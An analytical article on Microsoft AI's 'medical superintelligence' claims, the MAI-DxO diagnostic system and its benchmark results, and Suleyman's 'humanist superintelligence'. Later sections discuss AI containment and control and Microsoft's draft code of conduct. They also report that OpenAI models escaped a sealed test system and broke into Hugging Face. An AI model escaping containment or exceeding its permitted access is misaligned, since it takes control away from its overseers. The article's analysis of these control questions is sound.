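# Dominic King, Microsoft's "path to medical superintelligence" and humanist superintelligence

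## Dominic King and the June 2025 announcement

Dominic King, a former surgeon in Britain's National Health Service, leads the health team at Microsoft AI, the division responsible for consumer AI products such as Copilot. Since 2025 King and the division's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, have described the team's goal as "medical superintelligence", meaning AI that outperforms doctors at diagnosis and, in later statements, at other clinical work too. The goal is part of Suleyman's wider programme, "humanist superintelligence", which he defined in Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* as very advanced AI that serves people and stays within limits.

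King and Harsha Nori, the health team's head of AI, set out the medical goal on 30 June 2025 in a post on the division's website, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025). They presented a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO that had solved up to 85% of a set of very hard published hospital cases, compared with 20% for a group of practising doctors. They used that result to support claims about what AI can do, whom it could reach and how much money it could save, but those claims go well beyond what the test measured.

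### From surgery to Microsoft

King studied medicine at the universities of St Andrews and Manchester and then practised as an academic general surgeon at Imperial College London, according to a biography from The King's Fund, a British health charity. As part of his doctorate in behavioural economics, he co-wrote Mindspace, a report on designing public policy around how people actually behave, which the UK government's Behavioural Insights Team used as its first operating framework. He also co-founded Hark, which made software for managing clinical tasks. Google bought Hark in 2015 or 2016 (the biographies differ), and King left his full-time university post in 2016, as he recounts in Imperial College London's *Dr Dominic King*.

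He went on to lead the health team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. In November 2018 DeepMind (2018) announced that the group behind Streams, its app for nurses and doctors, would move to Google under King's leadership. The rest of the health team joined Google Health in September 2019. In an explanation of the work that DeepMind (2019) published at the time of the second move, King, a surgeon, complained that even advanced hospitals still ran on "clunky desktop systems and pagers", while thousands of patients died every year of avoidable conditions such as sepsis. The research he listed consisted of separate systems for separate jobs. One detected eye disease from scans, another helped plan radiotherapy, and another predicted up to 48 hours ahead that a patient would deteriorate.

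After Google, King ran a clinical technology group at the American company UnitedHealth Group. Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, then brought him to Microsoft. Semafor reported in *Microsoft’s growing AI health ambitions* (2024) that Suleyman hired several DeepMind staff in December 2024 for a new consumer health unit, and Windows Central, citing the Financial Times, named King as its vice president. Streams was a tool for hospital staff, whereas the Microsoft unit works on products that members of the public use on their own phones, often with no clinician involved.

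### Language models and superintelligence

The technology had changed as well. A language model is a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Developers train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and work through a problem in steps. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are families of language models. A program that reads eye scans can do nothing else, but a single language model can ask about symptoms, propose a blood test and explain the result. Suleyman told Park (2025), in the TIME magazine article *Microsoft’s AI Is Better Than Doctors at Diagnosing Disease*, that a decade earlier medical AI handled yes-or-no tasks, such as finding tumours in images, and that it now holds fluent conversations.

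MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, software that directs one or more language models through the steps of a task. It got its best result in June 2025 with OpenAI's o3 model, so some of the capability Microsoft was announcing came from another company.

"Superintelligence" usually means AI that far exceeds human ability. Writers differ on whether it must do so at nearly everything or only in one field, and the narrow reading is very permissive, since a chess program would qualify. Journalists often use the word even more loosely. In Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), it covers systems that "equal or surpass" human intelligence across a broad set of disciplines. The difference between equalling and far exceeding human ability matters a great deal in medicine. A machine that matched cardiologists at cardiology, neurologists at neurology, and so on through the specialties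 would have a wider range than any doctor alive, but would be no better than each specialist at that specialist's own work.

King and Nori did not say which of these they meant. The word "superintelligence" appears only in the title of their post, and the closest phrase in the body is a closing reference to "the power of machine intelligence". The strong language came from Suleyman, who told WIRED the same day that Microsoft had taken "a genuine step toward medical superintelligence". Becker's Hospital Review repeated his remark to hospital managers in *Microsoft takes step toward ‘medical superintelligence’*.

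Suleyman also defined medical superintelligence, if an unsigned interview on a news blog quotes him correctly. In Antera News' *Microsoft's AI Health Research Nears 'Medical Superintelligence' Breakthrough* (2025), he describes a model "multiple times better than the best humans in the world", with the breadth of all or most expert clinicians and the depth of any one of them. The June test could not have shown that anything met this standard, because the doctors in the comparison were 21 generalists, not the leading specialist for each case.

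### What the post claimed

King and Nori argued that medical exams make AI look more competent than it is. AI systems already had near-perfect scores on the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which American doctors must pass to practise, but such exams consist mainly of multiple-choice questions, which reward memory. King and Nori instead built their test around what they call sequential diagnosis, in which a doctor gathers information step by step before reaching a conclusion. For a patient with a cough and a fever, for example, the doctor might order blood tests and a chest X-ray and read the results before diagnosing pneumonia.

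Their central argument was that AI does not have to trade breadth of medical expertise for depth, as doctors do. A family doctor knows something about every organ system, a rheumatologist knows a great deal about one area, and no single physician can cover everything in the hospital cases that Microsoft used. They concluded that AI can show clinical reasoning abilities that in many respects exceed "those of any individual physician".

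The premise seems right, since a model that has read the literature of every specialty has a range that no medical career allows. But the conclusion depends heavily on the word "individual". King and Nori say these cases often need several specialists, so a patient would normally see a team, and a machine could outperform each doctor individually and still do worse than the team. "Any" is also a stretch from a sample of 21. Some of the coverage dropped even King and Nori's qualifications. The headline on Park's article, for example, says simply that Microsoft's AI is better than doctors at diagnosing disease.

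King gave TIME a further reason to expect AI to have an advantage. "We all have confirmation bias," he told Park, giving the example of a clinician who decides that a patient is just like one from last week, whereas AI "is thinking slightly differently". This is plausible, since a language model has no memory of last week's patients. But it learned from text that people wrote and may have picked up their habits of error, so it could be free of this particular bias and still have others.

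King and Nori counted over 50 million health-related sessions a day across Microsoft's consumer products, from a first question about a sore knee to a late-night search for an urgent-care clinic. They wrote that billions of people face barriers to better health, including late and mistaken diagnoses. AI could let patients manage routine parts of their care themselves and give clinicians expert support on difficult cases. Suleyman went further with Park, speaking of bringing the best expert diagnosis to everyone in the world at an "unbelievably affordable" price. He estimated that getting the best medical advice of all kinds to everybody would take five to ten years.

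The 50 million figure counts people who bring health questions to Microsoft, including through ordinary web searches, so it is weak evidence of how many want a diagnosis from a machine. MAI-DxO did well on some of the hardest published cases, but most people searching Bing have everyday complaints such as sore knees. Skill at hard cases may not carry over to these complaints, where usually nothing much is wrong and the usual mistake is to investigate anyway. King and Nori acknowledged that the system still needed testing on common complaints. They did not address the more practical problem that MAI-DxO reaches its answers by ordering tests, which people who cannot get to a clinic cannot get.

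The third claim was about money. King and Nori noted that US health spending is approaching 20% of GDP and cited an estimate that up to a quarter of it does little for patients. In their test, MAI-DxO was more accurate than the doctors and spent less on investigations. They had first looked at cost because they suspected the AI might be getting its answers by ordering every investigation. They warned that an AI without a spending limit could well do this, regardless of the discomfort or delay for the patient, so they made it possible to run MAI-DxO within a budget.

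This finding caught the attention of Eric Topol, the director of the Scripps Research Translational Institute, who had advised on the project and told Park that the AI was "much less expensive" as well as more accurate. The result is useful for checking whether the software gained accuracy by ordering more tests, but it is weak evidence about national spending. The 5% covers every kind of low-value care, while the experiment priced only the tests requested on the way to a diagnosis, using virtual charges. King and Nori said they had left out many downstream costs. Treatment and the follow-up after a wrong answer are obvious examples.

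### Deployment and the doctor's role

In the post, King and Nori called the system a research demonstration. No regulator had cleared it for clinical use, and they said approval would require safety testing, clinical validation and regulatory review. They wanted evidence from real clinics and rules to govern such systems before any broad release. The paper behind the post had not yet been peer reviewed. King and Nori also disclosed that the doctors in the comparison had worked without colleagues, textbooks or AI tools, which matters a great deal when interpreting the 20% score.

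King said much the same to reporters. He told Park that the team was on a "journey to create the evidence base", and Antera News reported that he expected a "multi-year journey" with much involvement from the health system. Outsiders were blunter. Topol called the work impressive but told Park that it would not change medical practice until Microsoft took it out on "the real medical highway". Keith Dreyer, chief data science officer at Massachusetts General Hospital, where the test cases came from, doubted that the results brought such systems any closer to approval. The US Food and Drug Administration had not yet decided whether such systems count as medical devices.

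King and Nori said that AI will complement doctors, not replace them. They argued that a doctor's job is much broader than diagnosis and includes handling ambiguity and earning the trust of patients and families, which AI "isn't set up to do". In a statement to Fortune for Mikhail's *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases* (2025), King said, "Doctors aren't going anywhere." He said AI would help them reach a diagnosis and a care plan faster but could not replace human connection.

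This defends the profession by pointing to everything doctors do except diagnosis, and the post's claims about diagnosis weaken that defense. If the software reasons better than every individual physician on hard cases, the physician who signs off its answer is the weaker diagnostician. Suleyman assured Park that clinicians can follow the system's reasoning and oversee it in real time. That works as a safeguard only if doctors can tell when the reasoning has gone wrong, which the June experiment did not test. Patients who manage routine care themselves would also make fewer appointments, so the software would do more than complement doctors, though it would fall well short of replacing them.

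### How King uses the word

In press coverage from summer 2025, King is quoted on trust, evidence and the benchmark, while the talk of superintelligence comes from Suleyman. King's topics at CES, the Las Vegas technology fair, in January 2026 look similar. CES's *Dominic King* lists him for one session on AI agents in health care, subtitled "Beyond the Hype", and another on AI and ageing. It describes his unit's purpose as applying generative AI to consumer health.

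By March 2026, King was using the word "superintelligence" freely. Discussing the launch of Copilot Health, a Microsoft service that interprets people's medical records and data from their wearable devices, he told the nursing site Nurse.org, "This is our path toward medical superintelligence" (*Microsoft Launches Copilot Health 'Hub'*, 2026). *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026), the launch post King co-signed, defines medical superintelligence as health AI that can "ultimately combine" a general physician's wide knowledge with a specialist's depth, a definition the June 2025 announcement had lacked.

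The June 2025 post had already used this formula, crediting AI with blending breadth and depth. King said nearly the same in an interview for Fierce Healthcare's *Microsoft unveils Copilot Health as an AI health companion for consumers*, where he placed Microsoft "on the path to medical superintelligence" and in the next sentence described AI as now able to provide both. If the term means only that combination, then by these accounts medical superintelligence already exists. If it means several times better than the best humans, as Suleyman is reported to have said, then breadth and depth do not define it, and Microsoft has yet to say how anyone would measure what else it requires.

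King's language is much more modest when he describes what users get. In the same interview with Fierce Healthcare, he said that Copilot Health was "not a substitute for medical advice" and gave no definitive diagnoses or treatment plans, only support around them. Microsoft's wording has varied in a similar way. The byline on Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* is "Health Superintelligence team", but the text describes what it offers patients as "expert medical intelligence". In October 2026, Microsoft AI returned to "superintelligence" in the title of *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the follow-up to King and Nori's post.

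## How the diagnostic system worked and what the 2025 test showed

The scores in King and Nori's announcement, 85% for the machine and 20% for the doctors, come from a simulation. Doctors and language models typed requests into a text interface, and other software answered on the patient's behalf. Microsoft's researchers described the set-up in a paper they released with the announcement. The paper reports the 2025 results, and a revised study followed in the journal Science in October 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

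### The simulated patient

The researchers built the test, which they named the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), from 304 Massachusetts General Hospital case records that the New England Journal of Medicine publishes to teach doctors. In each case, a doctor or an AI system first reads a sentence or two about a patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

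Earlier studies had used the same series but provided all the facts at the start. Google's researchers, for example, gave a language model a summary of each case and let it list ten possible diagnoses. The right one was on the list 59% of the time, against 33% for doctors. In SDBench, the player has to find the facts before choosing a diagnosis. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since the late 1960s, with programs for kidney disease and later for pathology and trauma. Experts had to supply the probabilities linking each finding to each disease, which was so laborious that few hospitals ever used the programs.

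A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case record and reveals a finding only if the player asks for it. Players often order tests that the hospital never ran, and then the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. If it replied that no result existed, the player could guess that the real doctors had pursued a different diagnosis.

Another language model, the Judge, compares the player's diagnosis with the published one and grades it on five levels. The top grade is for a full match, and the second is for an answer that gets the core disease right but misses a detail that would hardly change the treatment. The third is for an answer that has the right general kind of disease but a serious error, for instance about its cause or location, and the bottom two are for answers that are mostly or completely wrong. SDBench counts only the top two grades as correct, so a doctor who recognised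 the right family of diseases but named the wrong member scored the same as one who had no idea. The 80% of cases that the doctors got wrong could therefore include some partly right diagnoses.

Each case also has a total cost, made up of doctor visits and tests. Each visit has a flat charge that covers the questions asked. Software prices each test by matching the request to an American billing code. The total leaves out the patient's travel, the doctor's time writing reports, and any pain, risk or waiting. The researchers called their figures first-order approximations, useful mainly for comparing one diagnostician with another.

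### One model in five roles

MAI-DxO, Microsoft's player for this game, is a set of instructions that makes a language model act as a panel of five doctors. It has no medical knowledge of its own. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* lists the doctors' names. Dr Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of likely diseases and revises it after every result. Dr Test-Chooser picks the tests that would best separate the leading candidates, and Dr Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. Dr Stewardship asks whether a cheaper test, or just a question, would give the same information. Dr Checklist handles quality control. The panel then agrees on its next move, which can be up to five questions, up to three tests or a diagnosis.

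All five doctors are the same model, so they have the same knowledge and probably the same blind spots, which makes them much less independent than five real doctors. The roles help by making the model do things it tends to skip. In cases where MAI-DxO and plain o3 (the model given only a basic prompt) disagreed, the researchers found that o3 often stuck to its first impression. It also ordered tests that were reasonable but not the most informative for the money.

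One of these patients was in hospital for alcohol withdrawal and had drunk hand sanitiser. Plain o3 pursued antibiotic poisoning as the cause, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. In MAI-DxO's first round, Dr Hypothesis raised possible exposure to a toxin in the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitiser, the patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed it, at a total cost of $795.

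The researchers ran MAI-DxO in several settings. In one, it answered from the opening description alone, and in another it could ask questions but not order tests. In the budgeted setting, a separate call to the language model kept a running total of costs, and the panel could cancel tests after seeing the price. Another setting had no budget. In the most expensive setting, the ensemble, several panels worked on the case independently and another panel chose the best answer.

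### One case from start to finish

The researchers printed the full transcript of one case. The journal published the case on 26 June 2025 and they ran MAI-DxO on it the same day, so it cannot have been in o3's training data. In the opening description, a 63-year-old woman was breathless and swollen, and had thickened soft tissue at the back of the abdomen, in the middle of the chest and around the heart and blood vessels.

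MAI-DxO first asked five questions about her symptoms, medicines and past operations. The Gatekeeper answered from the record that she had been short of breath for two months, needed three pillows at night, and was thirsty and passing a lot of urine. It invented her list of medicines, which included desmopressin, a hormone drug. A second round of questions, on joint pain, dry eyes, work, smoking and family illness, revealed little. In the third round, the panel asked why she was taking desmopressin and whether she had had any scans. The Gatekeeper invented the reason, answering that specialists had diagnosed central diabetes insipidus, a hormone disorder that causes thirst and heavy urination. The scans were real and showed thickened tissue around both kidneys and the aorta.

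The panel then ordered its first tests. It considered IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that produces scar-like masses, the most likely diagnosis. Second was Erdheim-Chester disease, a very rare blood cancer in which immune cells called histiocytes build up in the bones and organs. Lymphoma was third. Dr Test-Chooser proposed a blood test for the IgG4 antibody and some routine blood work. Dr Challenger noted that signs of disease in the bones would make Erdheim-Chester the most likely diagnosis, but accepted that the blood test was quicker and cheaper, and Dr Stewardship approved. The antibody level came back normal.

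Erdheim-Chester moved to the top of the list. The panel ordered a biopsy of the tissue around the kidney, X-rays of the thigh and shin bones, and a test for the BRAF V600E mutation, which is common in the disease. All three results fitted, and MAI-DxO diagnosed Erdheim-Chester. The software then prompted it to state whether it was sure and whether any other test could confirm the answer or rule it out. MAI-DxO repeated the diagnosis, which was correct.

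The transcript shows good medical reasoning, and it does not look like recitation. But the case was easier than the one the hospital faced, because the opening description included the scan findings, which a family doctor seeing a breathless woman would not have. The Gatekeeper also generated most of the decisive evidence, namely the normal antibody level, the appearance of the biopsy and the X-rays. Only the mutation result came from the record. A model given the answer will tend to write textbook results, whereas a real biopsy can miss the diseased tissue or be unclear. The doctors worked with the same Gatekeeper, so this does not explain why they did so much worse, but it suggests that the machine's score of 80% or more would be lower with real laboratories.

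### Accuracy and cost

The researchers recruited 21 doctors in the United States and Britain, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. Each completed about 36 cases in random order, without learning which answers were right. They averaged 11.8 minutes, 6.6 questions and 7.2 tests per case. The best doctor got 41% of cases right, which was worse than GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that also spent less.

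| Player | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, ensemble | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The rows for the AI systems cover all 304 cases, while the doctors' results cover only the 56 most recent, which the researchers had kept hidden from the development team until the design was final. Using the larger set did not make the AI look better. In a run on those 56 cases alone, MAI-DxO with o3 solved 47 (83.9%).

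The 85% and the saving over doctors come from different settings. King and Nori put them together at the top of their post, where they follow the 85% with the claim that MAI-DxO also reached the right diagnosis "more cost-effectively than physicians". The ensemble, which scored 85.5%, spent more than twice as much per case as the doctors. The setting that spent about a fifth less than the doctors scored 79.9%. "Cost-effectively" is defensible if it means cost per correct diagnosis, which was about $8,400 for the ensemble and $15,000 for the doctors. But King and Nori also claimed lower overall testing costs than the doctors, which is true only of the cheaper settings.

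Most of MAI-DxO's lead over the doctors came from o3 rather than the orchestrator. On its own, o3 scored 59 percentage points higher than the doctors, and MAI-DxO with no budget limit scored 62 points higher. The orchestrator's gain of about three points, or ten of the 304 cases, was not statistically significant, but the ensemble's gain of seven points was. In an interview with CMSWire, a member of the Microsoft team put the improvement over the underlying models at "about 10% or so". That is believable as an average, since weaker models gained more from the five roles than o3 did, but it overstates what MAI-DxO added to o3, the model behind the headline score.

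The same interviewee predicted that as AI models become interchangeable, "all the value" will come from orchestration and from building the models into products. The accuracy figures support this poorly, but the cost figures support it much better. MAI-DxO cut o3's spending by 40% without a budget limit and by about 70% with one, and was slightly more accurate than plain o3 in both cases. Running the models cost only about 15 cents a case, so almost all of the saving came from ordering fewer or cheaper tests.

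### The objections

Many critics suspected that the models had memorised the answers. In Mind Matters' *Is Microsoft’s New AI System Better Than Doctors?* (2025), Jeffrey Funk argued that o3 and the others had most likely trained on the published cases, like students who had seen an exam's questions and answers beforehand. A good test would use new material, he wrote, and "Microsoft didn't do this". In fact, Microsoft's test did include new material. The journal published most of the 56 held-back cases after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older ones. King and Nori left this out of their post, which may be why Funk missed it. Fifty-six cases is a small sample, and some of them may still have been in the training data, but memorisation cannot account for a gap of 60 points.

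The size of the human sample is also a smaller problem than the kind of doctor tested and the rules they worked under. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, a commentary on a BMJ blog, called 21 generalists too few for broad conclusions about human diagnostic ability. But the 21 made 764 diagnoses between them, and none of the doctors came close to the system's score. More doctors of the same kind, working under the same rules, would very probably have scored about the same.

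Dominic Ng, a doctor, called the comparison "rigged" in a thread on X that the blog New Savanna (2025) reproduced. He compared making the doctors work alone, without even a web search, to testing a chef who may not use recipes or taste the food. King and Nori had already defended the rule, saying it allowed "a fair comparison to raw human performance". The researchers' paper gives a more practical reason for barring web searches. The cases are online, so a search could have turned up the answer, and some search engines now show AI-written summaries.

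That justifies banning Google but not textbooks, which would not have contained a case from 2024 or 2025. Comparing "raw" performance also favours the machine, because o3 had learned in training much of what the doctors would have looked up. The researchers set no time limit, but the doctors had little reason to spend long on each case because they were asked to get through as many as possible and no real patient was involved. Their 20% is therefore best read as a low estimate of what generalists can do with such cases.

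Specialists would presumably have done better, at least on cases in their own field. The researchers said they chose generalists because the cases cover so many diseases, and they acknowledged that a generalist would normally refer such patients to someone else. When cancer is suspected, a family doctor's job is to recognise that something is wrong and send the patient to an oncologist, but SDBench scored family doctors on the oncologist's part of the work. The researchers also asked whether AI should be compared with single doctors or with whole hospital teams, and left the question open. Comparing the AI with the team that treated these patients would be awkward, because the Judge's answer key consists of the diagnoses that the hospital's own doctors reached.

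Carvalho and colleagues cite a 2025 review of 83 studies in which generative AI was right 52.1% of the time, about level with non-expert doctors and well below experts. Many of those studies tested models older and weaker than o3, so the review does not show how specialists would have compared with MAI-DxO. SDBench does not show this either, because no specialist took it. The researchers suggested that the result is most relevant to doctors in remote or poor areas, who work without specialists.

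The most serious objection is that nobody in the test was well. Ng pointed out that 95% of sore throats are viral, while the SDBench patient with a sore throat was a 29-year-old woman with a much rarer condition. A system tested only on patients like her might order a biopsy for everyone with a sore throat. As a made-up example, if one sore throat in 10,000 were a cancer and the system ordered biopsies for 2% of the harmless ones, it would order about 200 needless biopsies for every cancer it caught and could still get a perfect score on SDBench.

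Microsoft had no real answer to this. In the paper, the researchers acknowledge that none of the patients were healthy or had harmless conditions, so they could not measure false positives, the cases in which a system finds a disease that is not there. Ng went slightly too far in saying that the test ignored the question of when to stop, because SDBench charges for every diagnostic test and lets the player decide when to commit to a diagnosis. But a player could never be right by deciding that a headache was just stress, or that it was best to wait and see. The description of the woman with Erdheim-Chester disease ended by stating that doctors had made a diagnosis, so MAI-DxO had evidence before its first question that there was something to find.

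## Humanist superintelligence and the objections to the word in medicine

When King and Nori published their results in June 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred it from research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at all or most mental tasks, and capped the computing power it could use to train a model. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, quote Suleyman calling this "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size. MAI-DxO fitted within these limits because it needed only instructions for existing models.

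A renegotiated agreement removed the bar, and on 6 November 2025 Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team. He leads it, and Karén Simonyan, who came with him from the start-up Inflection in 2024, is chief scientist. Microsoft also kept working with OpenAI, an arrangement Suleyman described to Goldman and Kahn as "best-of-both". He told Axios that the team would need "a good year or two" to produce frontier models, meaning ones that rival the best in the world. The medical system he cited as evidence on the day of the announcement had achieved its best result with an OpenAI model.

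### The case for limits

Suleyman explained the team's purpose in an essay that Microsoft AI published the same day. He starts with the problem of keeping superintelligence safe, which he thinks nobody has solved. Superintelligence, as he describes it, would far exceed human performance at every task and would probably keep improving itself. Its developers would have to contain it (keep it secure and under control) and align it (make it care enough about people not to harm them). They could never stop, because a system they had made safe would keep changing. Every company, start-up and government would have to manage this, including the careless ones. He writes that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met "has a reassuring answer".

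Suleyman instead proposes humanist superintelligence, which would be a series of systems aimed at particular problems, mostly within one field, with real restrictions on their autonomy. He expects such systems to be easier to contain and align, and thinks they would still deliver almost all the benefits of AI. But in an interview with Albergotti (2025), *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, he said that developers will have to give up some capability to stay in control. For instance, people need to be able to control AI in language they understand, whereas the models work in columns of numbers that nobody can read.

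The first half of this argument is fairly convincing. A program that only reads eye scans is easy to check, because its makers can count its mistakes and it can't do anything else. The claim about benefits is much weaker, because Suleyman gives no reason to think narrow systems would achieve nearly as much as general ones. He also concedes that developers of less safe systems might move faster, so the danger he began with would remain even if restraint worked perfectly at Microsoft.

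A remark he made to Axios is harder to reconcile with the essay, in which self-improvement is the reason containment is an endless task. He said that performance gains "will come from recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps to make better AI, and that Microsoft was pursuing this too. He might answer that people can approve each step, and he did tell Axios that deciding when and how to let systems learn on their own was difficult. But safety would then depend on the people who approve the steps, and much less on whether the system is narrow.

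### Medicine as the leading example

Suleyman gives three examples of what humanist superintelligence could provide: a cheap AI companion for everyone who wants one, medical superintelligence, and plentiful clean energy, with cheap renewable generation and storage before 2040. Medicine fits his description of humanist superintelligence best, because a companion that teaches, organises, advises and supports people is not specific to any field, and his energy example ranges from battery materials to fusion. Medicine is also the only example for which he cites an experiment.

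"We will see the arrival of medical superintelligence in the next few years," he writes. He gives no year and no test for whether it has arrived. He describes it as "expert level performance at the full range of diagnostics", together with very good planning and prediction in working hospitals and clinics. This is a lower standard than the essay's general definition of superintelligence, which requires AI to far surpass people.

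Suleyman also promises that world-class clinical knowledge and treatment will be "available everywhere". In June he had told TIME that getting the best medical advice to everybody would take five to ten years. The November promise is bigger because it includes treatment. A nurse in a remote clinic could use software to identify a probable case of appendicitis, but someone would still have to remove the appendix, and Suleyman does not explain where the surgeons, drugs and operating theatres would come from.

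His summary of the evidence contains mistakes that favour the machine. He writes that human doctors "max out at about 20%" on the cases, but 20% was the average, and the best doctor in Microsoft's test got 41%. He adds that doctors need many more expensive tests, right after giving MAI-DxO's score as 85%, though the version with that score spent more than the doctors did. He also puts the success rate on such cases in the low single digits "even for domain experts", which is hard to reconcile with generalists getting a fifth of them right. These errors do not overturn the result, because MAI-DxO still beat the doctors by a wide margin. But he relies on that result in an essay about building AI carefully, and the correct figures were in his own division's paper.

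### Is a diagnostic system easier to control?

In Microsoft's test, MAI-DxO could only ask questions, order tests and name a diagnosis. It could not prescribe drugs, send emails or spend real money. If a hospital used it the same way, a doctor could read every request before acting on it, which would make it much easier to supervise than an AI agent acting freely on the internet.

But those limits came from the software around the model. OpenAI's o3 is a general-purpose model that can write programs or discuss tax law as readily as it can discuss a rash. It supplied nearly all of MAI-DxO's diagnostic skill, and very little came from anything built for medicine. This is awkward for Suleyman, who presents specialised systems as an alternative to general ones. His best example suggests that building an excellent diagnostician starts with training a very capable general model, which somebody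 would then have to control too.

Suleyman could reply that "domain specific" refers to what a system is allowed to do, whatever else it knows. This reading is sensible because hospitals already limit what their staff may do, whatever their other skills, and restricting a general model is much cheaper than training a separate one for each field. It also fits the essay's emphasis on autonomy. But it would make humanist superintelligence a way of using powerful general models, and its safety would depend on the restrictions placed on them.

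Such restrictions can fail. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test system, got onto the internet and broke into the code-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026). Those models were taking a cybersecurity test, so the incident is weak evidence about a program that exchanges text with a simulated patient. It is more relevant to a diagnostic system in a real hospital, which would probably need access to patient records, and perhaps to the system for ordering tests, to be useful. Each connection would give the software another way to do harm.

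### The draft code of conduct

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft AI published the draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which explains in more detail what the division means by control. The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*), and the public had six weeks to comment. In a Reuters interview carried by Deccan Chronicle, Suleyman described it as a kind of constitution for the company's future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft to train any models. It planned a revised version for the end of 2026, to guide its models from 2027 (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*).

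Under the code's rules on human control, a model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, and it must not hide information from human auditors or obscure the record of what it did. When it works on its own, it needs an agreed stopping point and may not continue past it without new permission. If it can complete a task only by seriously breaking the code, it must fail the task. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, also explains that the code has the highest authority, followed by the policies of the "operator" (the organisation that builds a product on the model) and then the user's wishes.

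These are general rules, but some of them would apply easily in a hospital. The hospital could be the operator, so its policy on who may order a biopsy would outrank the preference of the doctor using the model. Models must also show people any lasting action before taking it, which would presumably include sending a biopsy order. Text from files, websites and other AI systems has no authority by default, so if someone had hidden an instruction in a scanned referral letter, the model should treat it as part of the letter and not obey it.

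None of this would prevent a wrong diagnosis, which is a more ordinary danger. A model could accept every correction, keep a perfect record of its work, shut down when asked, and still mistake a cancer for an infection. Patients would depend on clinical trials to show how often that happens, and on doctors to notice when it does. Hennis notes that Microsoft's draft is described in its own text as a "north star", and not as a guarantee of present performance or a substitute for safety, legal and governance processes.

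The code also has a large gap in coverage. It applies to Microsoft's own MAI models, and other companies' models aren't covered just because Microsoft uses or hosts them. The version of MAI-DxO that scored 85% would fall outside the code because it ran on o3, even though Microsoft designed the panel of doctors and made the announcement. Switching to an MAI model would close the gap. Until then, hospitals have reason to follow Hennis's general advice to buyers of Microsoft products, which is to ask which family of models is behind the feature they are using.

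The draft also describes a much broader superintelligence than the November essay's medical example. According to MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026), it opens by forecasting that superintelligent systems will surpass people at most tasks within the next decade, and it calls controlling them "one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced". Microsoft may partly have other companies' systems in mind. But a program that suggests diagnoses would hardly need rules against resisting shutdown, so Microsoft probably expects its own models to become far more general and independent than such a program.

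### Marketing, medicine and reliability

Goldman and Kahn, who cover AI for Fortune, called superintelligence "better marketing than science". They use the word for AI that might be wiser than all of humanity combined. In November 2025, they pointed out that no such system existed and that scientists disagreed about whether current methods could produce one. They also thought the term had become fashionable. Meta, for example, had renamed its AI operation Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, the same month Microsoft first announced its path to medical superintelligence.

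The doubt about methods has become less persuasive since then. In September 2026 Suleyman told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that models which had struggled to write one coherent sentence a few years earlier could now write flawless code and break into computer systems. Microsoft can also say that its medical goal is far more modest than being wiser than humanity, which is true but supports the charge of marketing as much as it answers it. "Superintelligence" is impressive because people associate it with the broad meaning, and Microsoft uses it for something much narrower. "Expert-level diagnosis" would describe most of what Suleyman's essay promises and would be clearer to hospital managers.

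A more specifically medical objection follows from King and Nori's own argument, in June 2025, that a doctor's job is much broader than diagnosis. If they are right, a machine could be the best diagnostician in the world without being superintelligent at medicine. Suleyman's essay adds planning and prediction to the goal, but the 2025 experiment tested neither. The best reply is that diagnosis matters out of proportion to the time it takes, because everything afterwards depends on it. A patient treated for the wrong disease gets little benefit from an excellent surgeon. This is a good reason to want better diagnosis, but it doesn't make "medical" an accurate description of a system that only diagnoses.

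Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, raises a different problem, arguing that Microsoft's customers are not asking for superintelligence and would be happy with "average intelligence with superhuman reliability". He was writing about business software, but the point seems even stronger for most of medicine. Someone with a sore throat needs reliability rather than a brilliant diagnosis. The system should almost never miss the rare dangerous case or send a healthy person for a biopsy.

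However, average intelligence would not have been enough for the patients in Microsoft's test. One woman had Erdheim-Chester disease, a very rare blood cancer, and a reliable system that lacked knowledge of it would have failed her every time. Intelligence and reliability both matter, in different proportions for different patients. The word "superintelligence" is a problem because it draws attention to brilliant answers in hard cases, which Microsoft has measured, and away from reliability in ordinary cases, which its 2025 test did not measure.

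Albergotti also argues that today's best models are powerful because they are unpredictable, and that a predictable one "wouldn't be powerful". If he is right, there is little hope of a system that is both brilliant and safe. But medicine does not require anyone to predict each answer. Doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing which patients will respond, because trials have shown how often the drugs work and how often they do harm. Similar evidence could justify trust in a diagnostic system. Topol was asking for this kind of evidence when he said that the system had to prove itself outside the laboratory.

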